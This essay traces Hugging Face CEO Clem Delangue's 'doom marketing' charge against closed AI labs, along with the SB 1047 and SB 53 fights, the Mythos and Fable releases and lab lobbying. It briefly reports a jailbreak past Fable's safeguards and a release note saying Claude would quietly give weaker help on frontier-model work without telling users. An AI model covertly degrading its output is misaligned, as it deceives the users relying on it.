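# Clem Delangue's argument that AI doom narratives serve closed labs

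## Delangue's case for open AI, 2023 to 2025

Clément (Clem) Delangue is the French co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used website for sharing artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023 he has argued that the biggest danger of AI is its control by a few companies, and that models anyone can download make the technology safer. In 2026 he added an accusation that his earlier argument had not relied on, that companies warning of catastrophe use fear to sell themselves. He calls this "doom marketing".

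Delangue started Hugging Face in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. Their first idea, according to Quartz, was a chatbot for teenagers. The company changed course after Google released BERT, an early language model, in a software format that most researchers did not use. Wolf converted it over a weekend, other researchers began adding their own models, and the collection became the business. Delangue told this story in Relentless' podcast interview *China, Robotics, & Open-Source AI* (1 December 2025). By then Hugging Face hosted more than six million models, datasets and apps.

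Delangue estimates that 99 per cent of Hugging Face's platform is free to use. The company earns its money from the rest, mainly business accounts and computing time. In August 2023 investors including Google, Amazon and Nvidia valued it at $4.5 billion, and Nvidia has since agreed to buy it. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) puts its annual recurring revenue above $100 million. Hugging Face therefore gains when open models spread, though one of its backers, Google, sells closed ones.

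A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that make it work. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but the term is loose because many developers withhold the training data or attach conditions. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. The closed labs in this dispute are the companies that build the most capable closed models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders can examine and test an open model as they please, but its developer cannot recall it, see what people do with it, or cut off someone who abuses it.

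### The alarm of 2023

Delangue entered the policy debate in the months when existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, became front-page news. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" (quoted in Dazed) and proposed that a government agency license the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that begins "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and had more than 350 signatories (Goudarzi, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to The New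 York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger, also signed.

That June, senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers, and listed spam, fraud and malware among their worries. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned* presents the letter as background to Delangue's appearance in Congress two weeks later.

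On 21 June 2023, Delangue told Perrigo (2023), for a short TIME profile titled *Hugging Face*, that the biggest risk is "power and understanding controlled and concentrated in the hands of a few". He testified before the House science committee the next day.

### The reasoning, step by step

In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) began by arguing that open models can be inspected. Researchers who have a model and its training data can audit it, look for faults and test remedies. His best example was watermarking, which marks machine-written text so that software can detect it later. A University of Maryland team researched the technique using OPT, an open model from Meta. He also cited a Stanford assessment of how far developers met the European Union's draft AI Act. BigScience, Hugging Face's own research project, was the only model provider to score above 75 per cent,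 while Anthropic and several others scored below 25. The watermarking example supports his argument well, but the scores are weaker evidence, because the draft law asked largely for documentation and disclosure, and a developer can document a dangerous model thoroughly.

He then moved from inspection to regulation. "Regulators can't regulate something that they don't understand," he told TIME in September 2023, in an interview for its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. That is a good argument for giving inspectors access, but they can examine a closed model without its public release. In the official hearing record, House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in auditing algorithms who testified alongside Delangue, noted that the British government had announced access to models from Google DeepMind and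 OpenAI, and urged the United States to match it. She also described companies silencing outside testers with threats of litigation, which supports Delangue's side of the argument. A company can withdraw or restrict the access it grants, but people who have already downloaded a model can test it without permission.

Finally, Delangue said in his spoken statement that openness gives civil society, nonprofits, academics and policymakers the means "to counterbalance the power of big private companies". Another witness, Shahin Farshchi, whose firm Lux Capital had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, said that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train. Few organisations can pay that, but many can afford to adapt a model that somebody else has trained and published. Delangue expected most businesses to want small, specialised models anyway, and gave the example of a bank's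 customer chatbot, which does not need to tell anyone about the meaning of life.

The claim that published weights disperse power was already in dispute. *Open (for Business)* (2023), a paper on the political economy of open AI, argues that some large companies use openness to entrench their dominance by setting development standards and benefiting from the unpaid work of outside contributors. The Maryland researchers could do as they liked with OPT, for example, but Meta alone decided whether it would have a successor. Free models lower the cost of building products, but they do much less to help anyone compete at the frontier, where the constraints are chips and money.

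Delangue therefore argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI in the sectors where risks are greatest, as it does with software, and leave the general technology alone. Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told the committee that nobody may know enough in advance to specify the uses of the largest models. He wanted such models tested before developers publish them, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". Delangue returned to the subject a moment later and said that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China. That may well be true, but it does not address Matheny's concern about irreversibility, and the committee moved on to other matters.

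### What he conceded, and what he left out

Delangue told the committee in writing that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors" and that every system needs safeguards, however open it is. He asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards. He did not demand that everyone publish everything, and the safeguards he listed were documentation, moderation, safety filters, licences that bind users to intended purposes, and gated access, where the publisher of a model decides who may download it. Gating can fail, as it did when LLaMA leaked after Meta had restricted access in much this way.

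Delangue's written testimony doesn't mention extinction or regulatory capture, in which an industry's established firms shape rules to their own advantage. It comes nearest to an accusation when it complains that "a few high-resource organizations" dominate the field and give outsiders little access to systems that owe a good deal to open research. At the hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of existential risks in her opening remarks, and another member brought up the Terminator films. Chowdhury answered the question about Terminator, and Delangue didn't respond to either remark.

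In September, TIME's interviewer pressed Delangue on whether fewer big developers would be easier to control. He repeated that concentration was the biggest risk, especially among organisations that exist to make a profit, and said that "more democratization creates more counterpowers and fewer risks". His answer addressed what the owners of a powerful model might do with it, but the objection was about what a careless or malicious person might do. Which danger is the greater concern depends on how much harm a single user can cause. If one user can do little harm, having many developers who can check one another is probably better than relying on a few to keep models safe. But if one user could cause a catastrophe, every additional copy adds a risk, and counterpowers help only if they can act in time. Delangue did not say how capable a model would have to be before his answer changed.

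### Others made the charge first

Several people who shared his enthusiasm for open models were already accusing the leading labs of seeking regulatory capture. The Fortune article *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) collected some of the bluntest statements. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned of chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" legally protected from start-ups and open source. Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, told a Los Angeles audience in September that incumbents were criticizing open source to the government "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Mollman noted that investors in AI start-ups might also gain from this view.

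Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", a remark that appears in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). In October he wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. Martin Casado, a colleague of Andreessen's, devoted a section of a statement to the Senate to regulatory capture by large technology companies. He also told senators, incorrectly, that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published in July, had already argued that strict rules on building and releasing models could centralise power even if their supporters sincerely wanted safety.

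Some support for Delangue's argument came from the closed labs themselves. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had been wrong to share its research openly, because doing so would be unwise once AI became very powerful. He added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". His remarks are good evidence that OpenAI closed its models partly for commercial reasons, but not that its leaders disbelieved their own warnings.

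Delangue argued about the effects of open models rather than the labs' motives. He said on POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI* that open models were necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. In the September interview he said that companies "might have good intentions" and spoke of respecting their different approaches. The Information described him in 2023 as a loud voice for open models and noted that he took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum on 13 September. No post or interview from that year has surfaced in which he accuses the labs of spreading fear for gain.

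### California, China and the interviews of 2025

In 2024 the debate turned to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Hugging Face's position on the bill is easier to document than Delangue's own. In a joint letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told the bill's sponsor that it would harm open-source developers as drafted. They argued that the developer of an open model has no more control over its users than the maker of a word processor, who isn't expected to guarantee that no one will write a ransom note with it. They objected especially to duties covering derivatives, the modified versions that other people make. They also praised the plan for a public computing facility, called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and asked for changes without questioning anyone's motives.

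The governor vetoed the bill in September. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had campaigned against it, celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He named Delangue, "who championed openness", among the people instrumental in defeating the bill. The piece's harsher criticism, that people were using "science fiction narratives" to advance their agendas, is Ng's, not Delangue's.

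By then Delangue was also worried about AI power concentrating in China. At the 2023 hearing, Congressman Ted Lieu had asked him how America could stay ahead if its rivals could copy open work. Delangue replied that America led because of open science. In late 2024 he warned on a French podcast that China was quickly taking the lead, as ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about 'censored' Chinese open source models* reported. Chinese developers were publishing excellent models, some of which would not discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. He said that if China became by far the strongest country in AI, it could spread cultural values that the West might not want. He hoped that no one or two countries would be much stronger than the rest.

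He took this further on the Relentless podcast in December 2025. He said that American start-ups were already building on Chinese models and that this was shifting control to China. This is in tension with his 2023 case. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its makers decide, which is supposed to be the reason to download it. But Delangue was now saying that whoever trains a model keeps some control over those who build with it, through its biases and their reliance on the next version. *Open (for Business)* had made a similar point about American companies. Delangue's solution was more American open models, so that builders would at least have a choice of suppliers.

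In the same interview, he came closer than at any other time before 2026 to making an accusation about motives. He said that around 2022 people in America "became scared of open source and started pulling up the ladder", an image that usually implies self-interest. But he introduced it with "for some reason" and named no culprit. He also said that some companies oversell AI, which creates fears of "sci-fi scenarios like Terminator". In that account, fear was a by-product of hype, and he had not yet said that anyone was using fear as the sales pitch. He also did not explain why he treated loss of control as science fiction but bias as a real problem.

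Delangue was more definite about incentives. He argued that a company that sells access to its models can spend the revenue on training better ones, and then finds it increasingly hard to share them, however good its intentions. "I tend not to trust people too much," he said. He had set up Hugging Face to prosper if open source did, and he offered this as a reason to trust the company. Because this also gives him a commercial interest in open models being seen as safe, there is reason to check his claims about their safety.

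## Delangue's charge that labs sell through fear, May and June 2026

Delangue began to accuse the labs of using fear to sell their products after Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

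The announcement was a warning, but it also partly served as a product launch. In it, Anthropic compared Mythos favourably with its next-best model and offered participants up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

Two weeks later Delangue wrote on X that he was hearing of renewed lobbying, in Washington and the states, "to ban or severely restrict open-source". He did not name the lobbyists. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of the year, and OpenAI $1 million. Both sums were record highs for the companies, but they cover lobbying on all subjects, so they can't show that either company wanted a ban. In July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic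 unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI nonetheless joined an industry appeal against restrictions, and that Dario Amodei denied Anthropic had ever advocated a ban.

### The Turing Post interview

Delangue set out the charge most fully in May, in an interview with the AI newsletter Turing Post. He said that people who assemble Hugging Face's small desktop robot come to like robots, and contrasted this with the "fear-based marketing" common in AI. When the interviewer asked what such marketing was for, he replied, "Well, it sells."

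His evidence was that companies connected to the programme had begun emailing Hugging Face to propose commercial agreements a few days after the Glasswing announcement. He didn't identify them. Some launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell computer security and had reason to see the news as a sales opportunity, whatever Anthropic's motives were. The emails suggest that somebody tried to profit from the alarm, but they don't show that Anthropic raised it for profit. The programme also didn't separate supporters of open and closed development. Its launch partners included Amazon, Google and Nvidia, all investors in Hugging Face, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

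Delangue's favourite precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, then published it nine months later. "And now we laugh about it," Delangue said. He made the same comparison on 14 May in *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on Open Source AI and the LLM Bubble* (2026), an interview with the online show MTS, where he predicted that everyone would be using Mythos in a few weeks or months and that there would be no catastrophe.

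He was nearly right about the timing. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of a newer Mythos model for the general market. But it had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this strength widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs, and it put safeguards of that kind on Fable. The release therefore does not show that the earlier caution was insincere. The GPT-2 comparison is also weak because OpenAI was guessing at what people might do with a text generator, whereas Anthropic could point to particular flaws that programmers then had to fix. GPT-2 shows that a lab can be wrong about danger and still get attention for it, but it is not much help in judging whether the next warning is wrong.

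Delangue did not object to companies keeping their models closed for business reasons. "There's nothing wrong with that," he told Turing Post. He was frustrated when they cited safety, which he thought was not usually the real reason. He also conceded that some of the people doing the marketing "genuinely believe that restricting access is important", though he considered them mistaken. This concession makes his charge easier to defend but narrower. He can say that warnings are profitable whether or not the people issuing them are sincere, but their profitability is not evidence that they are false.

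Delangue's remedy for fear was to let people build things and discover that AI is a tool and "not Robocop". Hugging Face had by then sold almost 10,000 of the robots, so it too had a commercial interest in its message.

### June: the posts and the government's order

On 9 June Delangue posted on X about the concentration of power, which he had described since 2023 as the biggest risk of AI. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who works on AI, replied that bigger risks exist. Much of the dispute about doom marketing depends on how people rank these risks. Someone who thinks monopoly is the worst outcome will resent any warning that leads to tighter control, while someone more afraid of losing control of AI may accept some concentration of power to prevent that.

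Anthropic gave Delangue's side a better example that week than the sales emails. It disclosed in the release notes for its new models that Claude would be less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and that users would not see when this happened. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) said the limit could be very broad, because many developers now build their own AI systems and might receive poor or broken code without knowing it. A supplier that can quietly decide which customers' projects get good answers has the kind of power Delangue worries about, even if it acts for safety reasons.

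According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control order from the government on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

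*At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that more than 100 security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June. It lifted those on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

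The warnings had now helped to take the product off the market, which counts against the charge that they were marketing. "You can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world," an official told Politico, and then expect the government to stay away. In a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained why such interruptions are expensive. A lab recovers much of the expense of training a model in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up, so each lost week matters. But the order helped Delangue's case in another way, because customers who had built on Fable lost it overnight and had no say, a risk that users of a downloaded model do not run.

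On 17 June Delangue endorsed a New York Times guest essay by Cal Newport, a computer scientist, that called on AI companies to stop "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, a post on his website, Newport asked readers to imagine Ford warning in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing about this while less cautious car makers existed. He thought Anthropic had done the equivalent that month with a report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Newport argued that if the labs believe their warnings, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

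Newport leaves out the possibility that a lab sincerely believes the danger is real but manageable, and that its withdrawal would leave the field to worse companies. He treats this belief as an excuse. It is certainly convenient for a lab, but it could still be true. His truck example also works partly against him, because a manufacturer that suspects its trucks catch fire ought to tell people. Its offence would be to go on selling them. Newport wants the labs to talk like ordinary consumer companies and to affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage. That would reassure people but tell outsiders less about what the labs think their models can do. Delangue has been asking for more such information since 2023, so he and Newport agree more in their complaint about fear than on how to address it.

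By 29 June Delangue was also talking about regulation. In the Bloomberg interview *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), the host began with a post by Delangue suggesting that the label was good marketing. Delangue replied that the labs had practised doom marketing for years, starting with GPT-2, so it was fair for the government to seek more transparency about their models. He said such large and fast-growing companies could cope with regulation, but asked officials not to extend the same constraints to start-ups and universities, which have no comparable legal and policy staff.

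### The argument in four premises

Delangue did not lay the argument out in order, but his statements from these months fit together like this:

1. Warnings that a model is dangerous attract customers and attention.
2. The same warnings justify restricting access to the model.
3. They also invite rules that large firms can afford to follow and small ones can't.
4. Developers of open models then fall away, and a few companies are left with the capability and the revenue.

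Delangue's argument doesn't require anyone in this chain to lie or even have a plan. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has made a harsher accusation that would require evidence of intent. Kahn reported his claim that Anthropic runs a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy based on fear-mongering. Delangue's argument still depends on every effect in the chain occurring, and some of them work against each other. For example, a lab that restricts its best model loses sales, so the attention it gains must eventually be worth more to it than those sales.

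The argument that safety rules would eliminate smaller competitors depends on compliance having fixed costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $100 million in annual revenue, roughly the size of Hugging Face, would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. A university group that sells nothing would have to find the whole sum elsewhere.

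A law that exempted small developers would cost the company with $100 million nothing and slightly handicap its giant competitor. Delangue was asking for something close to this on Bloomberg, so the danger he sees is that rules written for the frontier labs will be applied to everyone. An exemption based on a developer's size would cover a small company with a very powerful model, but one based on capability would not.

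### Can the warnings be marketing and also true?

Delangue also told Bloomberg that the most dangerous capabilities are concentrated in the frontier labs. If that is so, the labs' warnings are at least partly right. A warning can be both true and profitable, as when a smoke alarm maker warns about fire. But calling a warning marketing invites people to discount it, and Delangue had discounted this one himself six weeks earlier, when he told MTS that the fears about Mythos were overblown and that current models were safe to release openly. Perhaps he meant only that the closed labs' models were more dangerous than the rest, but not dangerous enough to withhold.

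His argument about asymmetry makes the warnings even harder to dismiss. He told Turing Post that risk grows when a few people have powerful capabilities and defenders do not. Defenders outside Project Glasswing missed very little if Mythos was mostly hype. But if they missed a great deal, Anthropic was right about the model's power, and the remaining dispute is over who should have had it.

On Bloomberg, Delangue gave three reasons for treating open models differently. He said most open models are smaller and less capable. They are also easier to inspect, as he had told Congress in 2023, whereas a closed service's guardrails can hide what its model is able to do. And they come from many small organisations instead of a few powerful ones.

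The argument from capability had already weakened by late July, when Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most open models will probably remain small, but a rule about dangerous capabilities only needs to cover the few that don't. The argument that open models are easy to test still holds as models improve, but so does Matheny's 2023 objection that nobody can take back a published model. By contrast, when officials became alarmed about Fable, they were able to have it withdrawn the same evening.

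As open models improve, Delangue could accept one rule for every model above a certain capability level. Amodei proposed something similar in July, when he called for mandatory safety testing of open and closed models before release. Delangue could instead argue that publication is safer however capable the model is. He leaned that way on MTS, where he compared restricting AI to tying everybody's hands because some people throw punches, and said the law should be used against people who misuse it.

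Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*, that no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks and let people publish any open model they like, whatever the government concludes about it. That is hard to dispute for a model that could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands. Delangue's reply on Bloomberg amounted to saying that most open models were not that dangerous. This was a reasonable description of June 2026, but it gives legislators no rule for the first open model that could cause a catastrophe.

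## Whether warnings of catastrophe benefit the closed labs

Delangue conflates three questions: whether the labs gain from warning of catastrophe, whether they issue the warnings for that gain, and whether the warnings are true. Answering one does not settle the others. A lab could profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe, or invent one that later turns out to be right. It could also lose customers over a warning that was sincere but mistaken.

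At a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November 2026, Delangue said his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, known as p(doom), was close to zero, according to Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026). Anyone who thinks the risk is that low will look for another reason why the labs keep warning of it, and profit is an obvious candidate. But whether the labs profit from the warnings doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

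Hugging Face has its own stake in open models, so the same reasoning about motive applies to it. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit Delangue's reassurance as well as Altman's warnings. In 2023 the AI company Generally Intelligent analysed more than 1,400 submissions to the Biden administration on AI regulation, and The Information concluded from the results that companies were looking out for themselves. Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders with their own reasons to avoid regulation were promoting the idea that safety warnings are a ploy.

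### Do the warnings bring in money?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether danger warnings raise an AI company's sales or investment. The claim that they do rests on anecdotes, such as the sales emails Delangue received after the Glasswing announcement, and on a plausible account of how warnings might have that effect.

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warning about AI also promotes it, because a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone sounds worth a huge share of society's resources. He observes that the warnings haven't hurt business. This doesn't show that they helped, because the products were improving over the same period and customers had other reasons to buy.

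One objection is that companies with dangerous products usually play the danger down. After Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #12* quoted a joke that cigarette and fossil fuel companies must have played down their dangers because they didn't want hype or a regulatory moat. The joke makes a fair point, but the comparison is imperfect. What makes a cigarette deadly is of no use to the smoker, whereas a model that can find software flaws for a criminal can also find them for a paying customer.

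Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, suggested that the labs may gain only from warnings that persuade people that superintelligence is coming anyway and that a responsible company had better build it first, and not from warnings that scare people into a boycott. Wright also reported that sceptics connect the warnings with the stock market flotations that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing, which investors expected to value each company in the trillions of dollars. The timing gives both companies a reason to sound important, but they had been issuing warnings for years before they were preparing to float.

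To measure the effect, a researcher would need to separate the warning from the evidence of capability that usually comes with it. The Mythos announcement contained both, and the flaws the model had found would probably have attracted buyers by themselves. Warnings that come without a product, such as one from an employee who resigns, would be a better test. If customer inquiries rose after those too, Delangue would have much stronger evidence than his emails.

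A proper estimate would also have to subtract the harm to the labs. The government's order in June took Anthropic's best models away from its customers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not become law and may never, but an executive who warned of extinction to boost sales would be taking a considerable risk that legislators might believe the warning and act on it.

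### What the labs asked lawmakers for

A company can capture regulation by supporting expensive rules that it can afford and its rivals can't, or by persuading lawmakers to require little of it. Delangue's argument depends on the first kind of capture. A lab pursuing it ought to want heavy legal duties and few exemptions, whereas a lab that wants to be left alone should prefer narrow duties, small penalties and the freedom to set its own standards.

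The labs' public statements mostly favour exemptions for small developers. When Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, he said repeatedly that it should cover only sufficiently powerful models, to avoid shutting out new companies or open models. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* explains why that may not be enough. A new company would lose the exemption and need a licence just when its model became good enough to compete with leaders such as OpenAI.

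The first real test was California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic initially offered its support only if the legislature amended the bill. The company wanted to remove civil penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent risk to public safety, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. It also wanted to cut the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator, and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power. Legislators removed the division and narrowed the penalties, but kept the rule for cloud companies.

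In a letter to the governor on 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected the burden to fall on large labs, itself included, while "largely exempting smaller players". It also welcomed the requirement that every large developer adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, since some competitors had no plan. Anthropic already had one, so the bill would have cost those competitors more. This would have given Anthropic a commercial advantage over other wealthy companies, but not over the start-ups and universities that Delangue worries about.

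OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on the same day. It argued that national security was a federal matter and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, because OpenAI objected mainly to California doing the regulating. Anthropic wrote in its letter that it feared Congress would not act in time, which answers that objection. More than two years later, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three major federal proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law.

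OpenAI opposed SB 1047 more strongly than Hugging Face, which had asked for changes. This counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted regulation to crush smaller competitors. It fits the simpler theory that the company favored regulation in general more than any particular bill.

After the veto, Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, which relied on disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists how legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the largest fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The higher threshold spared medium-sized developers,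 which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. Dropping the audits and reducing the fines weakened oversight of the largest companies.

Anthropic supported SB 53, and the committee listed two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. Anthropic (2025) said in its endorsement that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a law requires little change from its supporters. But Anthropic also asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, and a company that wanted only a token law would have had no reason to ask for either.

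That August, OpenAI (2025) asked the governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had done both. In the same statement it urged the state to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules, because "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI, one of the companies Delangue accuses, was making almost exactly his point about fixed costs.

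The final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers with less revenue must publish a short report and notify the state of serious incidents. Hugging Face, whose revenue is far below $500 million, would have only these lighter duties even if it trained such a model. Its sale to Nvidia would change that, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

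Delangue's fear that rules for the largest labs will spread to everyone else is harder to dismiss. The California legislature noted in the law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might need to legislate again. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a federal bill in 2026 whose full licensing scheme would apply only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. According to one early analysis he cited, the bill would not kill open source, but the regulator could move the thresholds. An exemption that a regulator can shrink protects a start-up less than one that only legislators can change.

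The clearest recent evidence of a lab trying to limit oversight is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic may have thought that nothing stronger could pass, but a company that wanted to burden its competitors with heavy regulation would probably not have written this bill.

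The argument that labs want to raise rivals' costs is stronger when the rivals are open models, which both labs warned policymakers about in July. In The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong*, Andrew Ng said that closed providers were lobbying harder because open models had almost caught up. That timing would make sense whether the labs feared competition or the models themselves, since a model becomes both more competitive and more dangerous as it improves.

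Anthropic did not sign the industry letter that summer in defence of open models. Willison pointed out that the letter supported distillation, which means using one model's outputs to help train another. Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial reason to dislike the practice, because it lets competitors benefit from their expensive training. Amodei said he worried that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States. Both that worry and his company's interest would be reasons for the lobbying, so we can't tell from it which matters more to him.

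### The evidence on sincerity

Joscha Bach replied to Delangue by name in June, but he addressed which risks are biggest, not anyone's motives. The argument over the labs' sincerity began three years before Delangue's accusation and was mainly about Altman.

Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI had no products then, so he can't have been trying to sell one. When Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence at the 2023 hearing and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs, Altman did not correct him and said only that the technology could "cause significant harm to the world". In *AI #12*, Mowshowitz thought Altman had deliberately avoided saying that everyone might die. Someone using fear to win a licensing law would have had a strong reason to say it. Altman did, however,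 sign the public statement on extinction two weeks after the hearing.

Two economists who commented on the hearing thought people were wrong to argue about Altman's motives. Eli Dourado doubted that Altman was acting selfishly, but thought he was wrong and wanted to debate the merits. Robin Hanson doubted that a chief executive's apparent sincerity should much affect anyone's view of a dominant firm seeking regulation. Mowshowitz agreed in principle, but noted that people were already citing Altman's supposed bad faith as evidence against regulation, which makes evidence of good faith relevant too. Hanson's advice is still safer for legislators to follow, because they have to live with the rule long after the chief executive has gone.

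Many people who warn of catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton since he left Google, have no closed model to sell. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), which would hurt the labs if many did. Such people may gain attention or research funding from their warnings, but not OpenAI's revenue. Their views are good evidence that an informed person can believe in the danger, though they don't establish what the labs' executives believe.

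Anthropic employees have provided evidence that the warnings are not marketing. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A company would not choose that as an advertisement. When people online dismissed that week's warnings as publicity, Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in a post quoted by Wright that the staff really were scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing".

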